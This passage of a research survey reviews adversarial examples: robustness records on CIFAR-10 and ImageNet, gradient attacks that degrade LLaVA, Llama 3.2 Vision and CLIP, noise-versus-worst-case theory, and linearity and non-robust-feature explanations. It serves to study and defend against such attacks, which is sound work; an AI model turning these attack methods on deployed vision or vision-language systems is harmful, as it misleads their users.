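Adversarial training has raised that figure a great deal. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) describes a rise in the best CIFAR-10 result from 44% to 71% over about six years. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 73.71% in 2024. Later that year, Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues raised the record to 75.28% in *MeanSparse* by modifying a network that was already trained. Their method replaces any internal value close to its average with that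 average, which blocks small variations. Bunzel still listed this network as the most robust on CIFAR-10 in July 2026.

The most recent gain, about 1.6 points, is less certain than the rest. The added operation has zero gradient near the average, so it may mask the information that gradient attacks use, as defensive distillation did. Square Attack does not use gradients, but an attack designed for this operation might be stronger.

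The best network therefore gives the right label everywhere within an L-infinity distance of 0.031 for at most about three quarters of CIFAR-10 test images. The failures include the 6.4% of images that the network mislabels even when they are unaltered, so instability does not explain all of them. Of the images it labels correctly without an attack, it still labels about 80% correctly under AutoAttack.

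Wang and colleagues trained an ImageNet network that labels 83.9% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 71.0% for L-infinity changes of up to 4/255, or about 0.016. They trained it only against L-infinity changes, but its robust accuracy is also 70.4% for L2 changes of up to 2. It drops to 46.7% for changes with an L1 norm (the sum of the sizes of the changes to each coordinate) of up to 75.

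### Whether scale will close the gap

Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of artificial CIFAR-10 data and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. They estimate that reaching human performance with current methods would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of 2024. Better training methods could reduce the amount of computation needed.

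To find out why the curve levels off, three members of the research team and GPT-4 labeled the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack fooled their best network. They judged 727 of the altered images invalid because the original object was no longer recognizable or the image appeared to show something else. If people labeled all the other test images correctly, their average accuracy would be about 90.5%, close to the predicted ceiling. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.7% to 79.5%. The study is small, and the attacks targeted the network rather than people, so it does not measure how robust human vision is.

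The earlier argument from the distances between photographs needs qualifying, because an attack can create a new image that does not resemble any in the dataset. If the altered image really shows a different object, a changed label is not a failure of local generalization of decisions. About 7% of the test images are such cases, and the network still gets about another 19% wrong.

The ImageNet results are more encouraging about scale. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, a larger network trained on more than a billion images had a robust accuracy of 68.2% under a 20-step attack, compared with 52.5% for a smaller one trained on about a million. They saw no sign of the gains leveling off. However, the allowed change to each image was half that of the CIFAR-10 experiments. Debenedetti and colleagues also find that extra computing power improves adversarial training less than it improves ordinary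 training.

### Vision-language models

Scaling up ordinary training helps against some changes. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on visible alterations such as overlaid geometric patterns. Ten times as much training data reduced the share of successful alterations by about 3 percentage points, and ten times as many parameters reduced it by about 13. But these tests did not search for each model's worst-case small change.

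Such searches still succeed against vision-language models, which take both images and text as input. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes projected gradient descent attacks that made LLaVA-1.5 and Llama 3.2 Vision less accurate at answering questions about images. Llama's accuracy fell less but started lower. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports tests of LLaVA with several image-reading networks, in which its scores fell at both 4/255 and 8/255. An attacker can compute gradients for these models because their weights are public. The results do not directly apply to closed models, where an attacker has to work from the model's outputs or reuse changes made for another network.

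Many vision-language models process images with CLIP, a network that encodes images and captions as lists of numbers and places matching pairs close together. It can classify a photograph by finding the nearest of several captions, such as "a photo of a cat". In *Double Visual Defense*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary CLIP model classified 76.6% of ImageNet photographs correctly this way, but 0% under attack at 4/255. Their version, trained adversarially from the start, scored 74.8% without an attack and 60.0% with one. On ImageNet-A, a set of difficult but unaltered photographs, it scored 46.1%, compared with 77.5% for the ordinary model.

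These failures occur in the encoding itself. For every photograph that the ordinary CLIP model had matched correctly, the attack made a wrong caption the nearest. An agent that judged familiarity by distance in such an encoding could make the error described earlier, in which a dangerous situation looks familiar.

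## Random noise and the size of the failing regions

A worst-case search can find a failing point near an input, but it does not measure how much of the neighborhood fails. Local generalization of decisions means worst-case stability, so a single failing point breaks it. A network has average-case stability if it answers correctly after most random changes within the same size limit. An agent that nobody is attacking may need only average-case stability.

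A network can be very stable under random changes to its inputs and still have no stability under worst-case changes. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PRBench*, measured both kinds of stability in 229 image classifiers. One ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network had 0% accuracy under adversarial attack. When they instead changed every coordinate by a random amount of up to 0.03, using only images the network labeled correctly without an attack, it still gave the right label 97.64% of the time. For about 90% of these images, it was right on at least 99% of the noisy copies. Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistically Robust Learning*, propose training networks to withstand most changes rather than all of them.

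### Why noise seldom crosses the boundary

A flat decision boundary is enough to produce such a gap. Suppose an input lies at distance r from the boundary, and we add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with standard deviation s to each coordinate. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can flip the decision, because the rest moves the input parallel to it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this part is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation s, whatever the dimension. The decision flips when that number exceeds r, which happens with probability

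Φ(−r/s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. The noise as a whole is much longer than s, because the squares of all d coordinates add up. Its length is about s√d.

To flip the decision 1% of the time, r/s must be about 2.326, so the noise must have a length of about

(√d / 2.326) × r.

In two dimensions, the noise is typically 0.6r long, which is shorter than the worst-case change. It is 24 times as long as the worst-case change for a CIFAR-10 image, and about 167 times as long for a 224 by 224 color image.

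If the length of the noise stays fixed while the input dimension d grows, the chance that the noise changes the classifier's label shrinks exponentially. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) prove this for random points in a ball around the input in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*. They also construct an exception in which typical inputs lie closer to the decision boundary as d grows, so random noise keeps a constant chance of crossing it. The difference between the effects of random noise and attacks therefore depends on the classifier leaving some margin around its inputs.

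### Changes that are only partly random

A change can also be a mixture of the two. Suppose an attacker has to work within m randomly chosen directions but can pick the worst combination of them. Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, prove that if the boundary is flat, the shortest such change that flips the decision is about

√(d/m)

times as long as the worst-case change. With m = d this is the worst case itself, and with m = 1, a single random direction, the factor is √d. An attacker who controls 1% of the directions needs a change only ten times as long as the worst case, however large d is. The ostrich changes to AlexNet averaged 0.0065 per pixel, so ten times that would be 0.065, which is still fairly faint.

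The result also holds for boundaries that curve gently enough. Roughly, a ball of radius 5rd/m must fit against the boundary on either side without crossing it. When m is 1% of d, that radius is 500r. For a single random direction in 150,528 dimensions, it is more than 750,000r.

Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four combinations of network and dataset, with 1,000 images each. The changes needed were on average 1.00 to 1.10 times the predicted length, for values of m down to 1% of d. These measurements do not cover single random directions, where the condition on curvature is hardest to meet. In a demonstration, they restricted the change to combinations of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016" at various sizes and positions, which span about one direction in 228. Such a change made the network label a photograph as a pineapple without visibly altering the image.

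Average-case stability is therefore fragile protection. Even if a source of inputs is random in 99% of its directions, small changes can still flip a network's decisions if something selects the worst combination of the remaining 1%.

### Errors under noise imply nearby adversarial examples

The flat-boundary formula can also be solved for the distance to the nearest error. If noise with standard deviation s causes errors at a rate p, that distance is −sΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. For example, an error rate of 1% at s = 0.1 puts the nearest error 0.23 away. Noise at this level has a length of about 5.5 on a CIFAR-10 image.

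Ford, Gilmer and colleagues checked this relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019). For each test image, they found the noise level that caused 1% errors, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances were close to the formula's prediction. The adversarially trained network deviated the most, and its errors were farther away than predicted. Adding noise with a length of about 31 to one ImageNet photograph of a panda made the network classify it as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and an attack found one at 0.189.

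On this account, adversarial examples are the points nearest the input in the same failing regions that noise occasionally reaches, so explaining them does not require a strangely shaped boundary. This makes them more relevant to an agent without an attacker, because they are a sign of errors that noise will also cause, though rarely.

Part of the connection between errors under random noise and nearby adversarial examples follows from the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. If Gaussian noise with standard deviation s causes errors at a rate p below one half, then at least half of the noisy images lie within −sΦ⁻¹(p) of an error, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This holds whatever the shape of the failing region. A flat boundary gives the largest possible median distance to an error, and the five networks that Ford and colleagues tested were already close to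 that limit. The theorem covers only images that already contain noise, so for clean images the connection rests on the measurements.

The formula also shows why it is so hard to achieve worst-case stability by reducing errors under noise. Cutting the error rate from 1% to 0.01% makes a flat boundary only 1.6 times as far away. Ford and colleagues calculate that even with very strong noise (s = 0.6), the error rate would have to be below 10^-15 before the nearest error was at a distance of more than 5.

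### Later tests

Sutton and colleagues compared attacks and random noise on two standard ImageNet classifiers. Their attack succeeded on 94% of the images for the first classifier and 97% for the second. They then tried 2,000 random changes on each of those images, up to ten times as large as the successful attack. For 97.5% of the images with the first classifier and 98.6% with the second, none of the random changes flipped the decision.

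The CIFAR-10 results fit a flat boundary less well. In a typical two-class problem, about 41% of the vulnerable test images were misclassified after at least one of the 2,000 random changes. If the boundary were flat and the attack had found the shortest change, the figure would be about 3 in 100,000. The boundary may curve toward the inputs, or the attack may have overestimated the distances to it. An overestimate by a factor of about 1.6 would explain the difference.

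Training on random noise has had mixed results. Ford and colleagues found that it moderately improved stability against attacks. Sutton and colleagues saw no significant improvement on CIFAR-10, and a large loss of accuracy. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, training with random noise raised accuracy under noise from 97.64% to 99.12% but left accuracy under AutoAttack at 0%. Adversarial training raised accuracy to 99.63% under noise and 46.34% under AutoAttack. Training for the worst case thus improved the average case too, while training on noise hardly improved the worst case.

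This does not hold everywhere. Ford and colleagues found that an adversarially trained MNIST network was less accurate under noise than an ordinary one (78.2% compared with 96.9% at s = 0.3). They think this is because its decision boundary is far from flat. The network appears to have learned to convert gray pixels to black or white, which blocks small changes but not large ones.

In *When adversarial examples are excusable*, Kindermans and Staats (2022) used an artificial visual task with a known boundary between the classes. With almost unlimited training data, ordinary errors clustered near that boundary, where people also find the images difficult, but adversarial examples appeared almost everywhere. Adversarial errors fell by 90% when they allowed only altered images that the task could have produced, and training on Gaussian noise had a similar effect. The amount of data may explain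 why noise training helped so much more here. On ordinary CIFAR-10 data, Ford and colleagues' network correctly labeled 99.9% of its noisy training images at s = 0.15, but only 77.5% of noisy test images.

### Thin pockets or large regions

Szegedy and colleagues conjectured that adversarial examples occupy low-probability "pockets" that random sampling around an input would rarely find, even though their search found one near every image. Later evidence supports the claim that failing points are both rare and close to the inputs. The MNIST networks that Szegedy and colleagues tested withstood noise larger than the adversarial changes, and *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples* (2015) also found that noise of 0.01 per pixel caused very few additional errors on MNIST.

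The word "pocket" is more doubtful because it suggests a small enclosed region. A flat boundary produces the same observations with a failing region that takes up half of all space. *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images* (2015) argued that thin pockets would be much less worrying than large, compact regions. Fawzi and colleagues summarize it as showing that adversarial examples fill dense regions rather than being isolated points. Ford and colleagues drew two-dimensional slices through image space in which an error found with noise and an error found with an attack lay in the same connected region, with a nearly straight edge. The size of the region matters for an agent whose situation drifts steadily in one direction, because the agent would soon leave a small pocket but could remain in a large region indefinitely.

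Ordinary sampling cannot measure how rare very rare failures are. Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, split the problem into easier steps:

1. Draw 10,000 random points from the neighborhood and score how close each one comes to failing.
2. Keep the tenth with the highest scores.
3. Copy these points and move the copies around at random, rejecting any move that takes a score below the cutoff.
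4. Repeat with higher cutoffs until points fail, then multiply the fractions kept at each step.

Nine steps that each keep a tenth of the samples, for example, correspond to a probability of one in a billion. Webb and colleagues tested the method on a small collision-detection network with 500 safety properties, of which 172 had known violations. It found violations of all 172, while ten billion ordinary random samples missed eight of them. On MNIST, the method could estimate failing shares as small as about 10^-109. On several image datasets, the failing share fell smoothly as the neighborhood shrank. Webb and colleagues warn that failing points can also form a set with probability zero, which random sampling will not find but an attacker might.

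### How often a smooth adversary meets a failing input

The guarantee for the agent that asks for help assumes a smooth adversary, which cannot give any set of situations more than 1/κ times its baseline probability. Plaut and colleagues use this condition to limit the default policy's mistakes, but it also limits how often an agent meets inputs on which its network fails, so it could make rare failures harmless.

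Let m now stand for the baseline probability of the failing inputs. At each step, the adversary produces one of them with probability at most m/κ. Adding this up over T steps, the chance of meeting at least one is at most

T × m / κ.

If m is 10^-12, κ is 10^-3 and T is a million, the chance is at most 0.001. The bound holds even if the adversary knows the network and reacts to everything the agent does, because the condition applies to every set at every step. It does not cover an attacker who adds a precisely calculated change to a photograph, because that attacker puts all the probability on one input. If single inputs have a baseline probability of zero, no positive κ allows this.

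The bound is useful only if m is small and κ is not. Noise tests around familiar inputs do not show that m is small, because a region can have a large baseline probability even if noise rarely reaches it from any of those inputs.

The problem with κ is worse, because *Smoothed Analysis with Adaptive Adversaries* (2021) uses the uniform distribution as its baseline. For images, this makes every combination of pixel values equally likely, so almost all images drawn from it look like static. Natural images are far more predictable, because neighboring pixels tend to be similar. Suppose, for illustration, that the earlier coordinates of a CIFAR-10 image always narrow the next one down to half of its range. Natural images then occupy at most 2^-3072 of the space, or about 10^-925. A source that produces only natural images gives this set a probability of 1, so κ can be at most 10^-925. With the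 same m and T as before, the limit on the chance of meeting a failing input becomes 10^919, which is uninformative because a probability can never exceed 1. The limit on the default policy's mistakes also contains the term 1/κ, so it becomes uninformative too.

A compact encoding of situations only partly avoids the problem. If the warehouse vehicle's speed and distance each stay within half of their range, κ can be as high as 1/4. But if a network computes those two numbers from a camera image, smoothness in the two numbers does not limit how often images that fool the network occur.

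### Choosing a more realistic baseline

The baseline can be non-uniform. Plaut and colleagues allow any fixed distribution, and *Smoothed Online Learning is as Easy as Statistical Learning* (2022) allows any distribution the learner can sample from. According to *Beyond Worst-Case Online Classification* (2025), recent work gets essentially the same learning results when the learner does not know the baseline, and can also weaken the strict limit of 1/κ.

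A baseline made of realistic situations can bring κ close to 1, but m then becomes the network's failure rate on realistic inputs. If the baseline is CIFAR-10 images with random noise of up to 0.03, ignoring images that the network mislabels without noise, m is about 0.024 for the ordinary network and 0.004 for the adversarially trained one, based on Zhang and colleagues' figures. Even with κ = 1, the upper bound on the chance of a failure reaches 100% after about 40 steps for the first network and 270 for the second.

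These rates are far from 10^-12. Confirming a rate that low with 95% confidence by ordinary sampling would take about three trillion samples with no failures. Webb and colleagues' method needs far fewer samples, but it relies on a score for how close an input is to failing, and it can miss failures that the score does not lead to.

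## Explanation from local linearity

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) argues that deep networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples because they behave too much like linear functions. A year earlier, Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that the cause was the networks' high nonlinearity.

### How small changes add up

A linear score multiplies each coordinate of the input by a weight and adds the results: w·x = w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d. An attacker who may change each coordinate by ε can lower this score most by moving every coordinate against the sign of its weight. The score then falls by

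ε × (|w₁| + … + |w_d|),

which is ε times d times the average size of a weight. The L-infinity size of the change stays at ε however many coordinates there are, but its effect on the score grows in proportion to d.

For example, suppose every weight is +1 or −1, and every coordinate is +0.5 for a white pixel or −0.5 for a black one. If the signs of the weights are unrelated to the image, the positive and negative terms mostly cancel, and the score is typically about 0.5√d in size. Now suppose an attacker changes each coordinate by 0.01. With d = 100, the typical score is 5 and the attack moves it by 1, which is usually not enough to flip the decision. With d = 10,000, the typical score is 50 and the attack moves it by 100, which is more than enough. Random changes of the same size would also mostly cancel, moving the score by only about 1 when d = 10,000.

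Goodfellow and colleagues point out that digital images often store brightness in steps of 1/255, so smaller changes should not affect a sensible classifier's output. They can still affect a linear score if the input has enough coordinates. Deep networks are not linear, but their designers deliberately keep them nearly linear to make them easier to train. The most common unit, the ReLU, returns its input if that input is positive and zero otherwise. A network of ReLUs therefore divides its input space into many regions and is exactly linear within each one.

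### One-step attacks and transfer

If deep networks are nearly linear, one step in the direction given by the signs of the gradient should be enough to fool them. To test this, Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the one-step attack described earlier. On MNIST digits with ε = 0.25, it fooled a linear classifier 99.9% of the time and a maxout network, whose units return the largest of several linear functions, 89.4% of the time. The maxout network's average confidence in its wrong answers was 97.6%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.1, a convolutional network misclassified 87.15% of the altered images.

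The MNIST changes were about 64 times as large as one brightness step, but the digits stay legible because nearly all their pixels are black or white. Because the changes are so large, these results have little to do with the argument about precision and are better evidence that the networks behave linearly over long distances. When Goodfellow and colleagues gradually increased ε for one digit, the scores for the ten classes changed almost linearly, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε.

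A radial basis function (RBF) network is less linear and gives confident answers only near certain stored points. It misclassified 55.4% of the digits altered by the attack, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered digits. Deeper RBF models were hard to train, and every one that resisted the attack had a high error rate on its training data.

Linearity may also explain why an adversarial example for one network often fools another. A change lowers a second network's score if it points even partly in the direction in which that score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained for the same task all resemble the same linear classifier, so these directions are similar. To test this, they compared the maxout network's mistakes with those of two other models. When an example fooled both the maxout network and a linear classifier,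 the two made the same wrong choice 84.6% of the time. For an RBF network, the figure was 54.3%. They acknowledge that linear behavior does not explain all the shared mistakes.

### A boundary tilted toward the data

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, object that the score grows with d as well. In the example above, the weights had nothing to do with the image, but training matches weights to images. Suppose the match is slight, so that 55% of the terms in the sum are positive and each coordinate adds 0.05 to the score on average. The score then grows as fast as the effect of the attack:

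| | d = 100 | d = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of changing every coordinate by 0.01 | 1 | 100 |
| Typical score, weights unrelated to the image | 5 | 50 |
| Change per coordinate needed to reach the boundary | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| Typical score, weights slightly matched to the image | 5 | 500 |
| Change per coordinate needed to reach the boundary | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging images of the digits 3 and 7 from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which multiplies d by 51. Fooling a linear classifier on 99% of the test digits took a change of about 0.16 per pixel at either size. But the added pixels mostly repeat their neighbors, so enlarging an image preserves the match between weights and images. The test shows that a high dimension is not enough by itself, but dimension could still matter.

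They also constructed a linear classifier with no adversarial examples. It classifies 10,000-pixel images whose left half is random noise and whose right half is entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. The trained classifier ignores the left half and weights the right half evenly. To reach the boundary, an attacker has to turn the right half gray, which a person would also see as halfway between the classes.

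Tanay and Griffin argue that adversarial examples appear when the decision boundary is tilted so that it lies close to the data. Suppose inputs have two coordinates. The first is 1 for one class and −1 for the other, and the second hardly varies, with a standard deviation of 0.001. The score x₁ puts the boundary at a distance of 1 from the point (1, 0). The score x₁ + 100x₂ gives almost the same labels on ordinary data, since the second term is usually about 0.1 in size. But with this score, lowering x₂ by slightly more than 0.01 flips the decision at (1, 0). Ordinary inputs almost never vary that much in the second coordinate, so a test on ordinary data would not reveal the problem.

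Overfitting can cause such a tilt. Tanay and Griffin replaced 5% of the black-and-white images with pure noise and trained the classifier again. When they penalized large weights, the classifier's weight vector pointed within about 3 degrees of the line joining the average images of the two classes. Without the penalty, the classifier fitted even the noise images perfectly, but its weight vector was about 87 degrees off that line and barely visible changes fooled it. A penalty does not always help, because its effect depends on how the input is encoded. After they rescaled the digit images so that every direction had the same variance, a penalized classifier had a test error of only 1.5%, yet a change of length about 10^-18 could fool it.

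These experiments concern linear classifiers, and Tanay and Griffin only conjecture that something similar happens in deep networks. Tanay, Andrews and Griffin (2018), in *Built-in Vulnerabilities*, showed that it can be induced by tilting the linear layers of trained networks along directions in which the data vary little. This made the networks more vulnerable without hurting their performance, but it does not establish that ordinary training produces the tilt.

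### Networks with random weights

The original argument works best when the weights have nothing to do with the input, as in a network before training, when its weights are random. Several theorems confirm that such networks have adversarial examples. Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, give a proof that shows how near-linearity is enough. They establish three facts, each with high probability:

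1. The score at the input has a size of at most S.
2. The gradient there has a length of at least G.
3. Within a distance of 2S/G, the gradient changes by at most G/3.

The gradient therefore has a length of at least 2G/3 throughout this neighborhood. Following it toward the boundary for a distance of 2S/G changes the score by at least 4S/3, which exceeds S and flips the decision. Because S and G do not depend on d and the length of a typical input grows like √d, the size of the change relative to the input shrinks like 1/√d. For a 224 by 224 color image, 1/√d is about 0.26%. The changes that made AlexNet label images as ostriches had a length of 2.5, or about 1.3% of the length of an image with a typical brightness of 0.5. The theory gives a plausible scale, but the match doesn't prove that linearity is the cause.

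Daniely and Shacham (2020), in *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, proved the first such theorem, for ReLU networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, replaced this condition with a milder one, that no layer is exponentially wider than another. They assume independent Gaussian weights and a fixed number of layers. For any given input, with probability at least 1 − δ, the change needed is at most

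c × √(log(1/δ) / d)

times the length of the input, where the constant c grows exponentially with the number of layers. The limit on depth is necessary, because they also prove that a very deep random network computes a nearly constant function. Such a network has no adversarial examples, but it is also useless. Montanari and Wu (2023), in *Adversarial examples in random neural networks with general activations*, removed the limit on width and allowed many kinds of unit besides the ReLU. Their proof needs the network to be nearly linear only in the direction of the attack.

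Convolutional networks, the usual choice for images, reuse the same weights at every position, so these proofs do not carry over directly. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) proved that adversarial examples exist in them too, using the symmetry of a random first layer instead of linearity. But the guaranteed distance shrinks as the number of channels (the values stored at each position) grows, and a color image has only three. Daniely and Mehalel obtained the smaller distance of order 1/√d and proved that one gradient step finds an adversarial example with probability at least 95%.

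Their result assumes that the number of layers is fixed, that the width does not grow too much from one layer to the next, and that the units are smooth, which excludes ReLUs. It also requires the number of channels, even in the input, to be at least some constant times the logarithm of the number of positions. For a 224 by 224 image that logarithm is about 11, and a color image has three channels, so the theorem covers it only if the constant is small.

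### From random weights to trained ones

A random network is an imperfect model of a trained one. Daniely and Shacham note that their random weights are similar in scale to those of real networks, but training also changes how the weights relate to the data. Bartlett and colleagues leave open whether trained networks stay nearly linear.

*Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022) extended the theory to "lazy" training, in which the weights of a wide two-layer network stay close to their random starting values. A single gradient step of order 1/√d still flips the decision, whatever training algorithm produced the weights. The theorem requires a width between about d^2.4 and exp(d^0.24). If the unstated constants are 1, no width satisfies both limits for inputs with fewer than about three million coordinates. In experiments, however, the robust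 accuracy of trained networks dropped sharply at about the predicted perturbation size. Robust accuracy rose as the weights moved further from their starting values, so the random-weight theorems probably overstate how vulnerable networks are when training has changed them a lot.

Random initial weights can also survive training and tilt the boundary. If the training data never vary in some direction, training never changes the first-layer weights in that direction, so they keep their random values. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that the gradient in these unused directions is probably at least √(au/2) long, where a is the share of hidden units that are active and u is the share of directions that are unused. If both shares are one half, this minimum is about 0.35. Starting with smaller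 weights, or penalizing large ones, makes the network more stable.

Real images meet this condition only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance. A large gradient also doesn't guarantee an adversarial example. To prove that a small change flips the decision, Melamed and colleagues need far more unused directions than hidden units. For inputs the size of a CIFAR-10 image, the proof allows at most eight hidden units. The theorem therefore doesn't cover larger networks, though the mechanism may well operate in them.

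*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) located the exact points along a line where a trained network passes from one linear region to another. An input and its one-step adversarial example lay in different regions, and the network crossed more regions in the adversarial direction than in a random one. These results refute a literal reading of the linear explanation, in which the network is exactly linear between the two points. The network could still be nearly linear there, which is all the theorems need, because a function can have many small bends and stay close to a straight line.

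Networks can be unstable for reasons other than their random starting values. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) analyzed wide networks with unlimited data and found cases in which reducing the test error can only make the network less robust. *On Adversarial Vulnerability of Vision-Language Models* (2026) still lists local linearity as a candidate explanation, alongside non-robust features and the geometry of decision boundaries.

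### A small margin compared with the gradient

Near-linearity makes a network easy to attack, but the defect is a score that is small compared with its gradient. If the score is nearly linear around an input, dividing its size by the length of the gradient gives the approximate distance to the boundary, just as m/L gives the exact distance to a straight one. Bartlett and colleagues describe one training method that tries to remove near-linearity and another that makes the network resist single-step attacks while preserving near-linearity.

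In the example with d = 10,000 and unrelated weights, the typical score is 50 and the gradient's length, which is also the score's Lipschitz constant, is 100. The boundary is therefore 0.5 away, or 1% of the input's length. Dividing every weight by 100 reduces the Lipschitz constant to 1, but it also reduces the score to 0.5, so the boundary does not move. A low Lipschitz constant is evidence of stability only if the score is large in comparison.

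Szegedy and colleagues concluded from adversarial examples that a smoothness assumption fails for deep networks. If the linear explanation is right, the assumption fails for a network's decisions but may still hold for the scores that determine them. A linear function is perfectly smooth, yet its sign can change within a very short distance of most inputs.

The guarantee for the agent that abstains instead of asking requires a Lipschitz constant for the reward. A Lipschitz constant for the score its network computes does not provide one, because the reward can jump where the score changes sign.

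## Explanation from predictive but non-robust features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that many of the directions networks rely on, even though the data hardly vary along them, are useful for classifying new images. Tanay and Griffin blamed overfitting for this reliance, but if overfitting were the only cause, the directions should be useless for new images. On Ilyas and colleagues' account, photographs contain faint patterns that predict the correct label, and networks learn to rely on them because ordinary training rewards only accuracy. An attacker can reverse such a pattern with a change too small for a person to notice.

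### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it tends to agree with the label, meaning that

E[y f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0,

where E is the average over the data. It is robustly useful if it still tends to agree after the worst allowed change δ to each input:

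E[minimum over δ of y f(x + δ)] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful, non-robust feature meets the first condition but not the second.

For example, suppose an input has two coordinates. The first, x₁, equals y 90% of the time and −y otherwise. The second, x₂, equals 0.01y 95% of the time and −0.01y otherwise, so it is much fainter but more reliable. As features, x₁ and 100x₂ have a usefulness of 0.8 and 0.9. An attacker with an L-infinity budget of 0.02 can lower these values to 0.78 and −1.1, so only x₁ is robust. Training for accuracy alone favors x₂, because a classifier that follows x₂ is right on 95% of ordinary inputs, compared with 90% for one that follows x₁. Under attack, the classifier that follows x₂ is always wrong, while the one that follows x₁ is still right 90% of the time.

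### Training on images that look mislabeled

To test whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10:

1. Train an ordinary network.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Change the image by an L2 length of at most 0.5 so that the network assigns it to the target class.
4. Label the altered image with the target class, even though it still looks like the original one.
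5. Train a new network on these images alone, and test it on ordinary images with correct labels.

With random target classes, the new network classified 63.3% of the test images correctly. Guessing would give 10%, and training on the original data gives 95.3%.

In a harder version, every class has a fixed target, so that every dog is labeled a frog. A network that learned from the visible content would then call dogs frogs. The new network gave the correct label for 43.7% of the test images and the shifted label for 16.2%. On ImageNet animal photographs in nine groups, accuracy was 87.9% in the earlier version and 64.4% in the harder one. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) repeated the two CIFAR-10 experiments and got 62.0% and 33.4%.

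If the changes had exploited only quirks of the first network, the second network would have learned nothing about real photographs from them. Ilyas and colleagues also ran a control in which they used an adversarially trained network, which should not rely on non-robust features, to guide the changes. With fixed targets, the new network's accuracy fell to 5.8%, and it gave the shifted label 65.5% of the time.

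The result also suggests why adversarial examples transfer, since networks trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same faint patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-target images. Adversarial examples made for the original network most often fooled the designs that learned most from these images.

### Filtering the training data

A second experiment goes the other way and tries to remove the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues took an adversarially trained network and recorded the values in its last internal layer for each training image. They then started from an unrelated image and adjusted its pixels until it produced nearly the same values. The rebuilt image kept the label of the image it imitated. In principle, only the features that the robust network uses still predict the label. An ordinary network trained on the rebuilt images had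 some stability, even though its training involved no attacks:

| Training on CIFAR-10 | No attack | L2 budget 0.25 | L2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from an ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from a robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |

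The training data therefore affect stability, but the filtering only partly works. When Crawford and colleagues repeated the experiment with L-infinity changes of up to 8/255, the network trained on rebuilt images was 2.0% accurate, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. They found that this network had gone back to using non-robust features. They argue that a robust feature can be made up of many non-robust ones, so ordinary training on robust-looking images can still pick out the non-robust ones.

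### The discussion in Distill

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published six comments on these experiments, together with replies from Ilyas and colleagues. One concern was that the altered images might leak robust features. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and the attacker can move it by 0.1. Random labels remove the feature's correlation with the label, but the attack then moves the feature slightly toward the assigned class, which creates a weak new correlation. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, calculated that robust features could account for at least 23.5% accuracy, out of 88%, in the random-target version. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, replied that the fixed-target version rules out this explanation because the robust features in that version point to the wrong class.

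Another commenter, Eric Wallace, suggested that the second network was merely copying the first. Engstrom and colleagues answered that the experiment works across different network designs, so the second network cannot be copying weights. If it copies features, those features must be useful, or it would do badly on real images.

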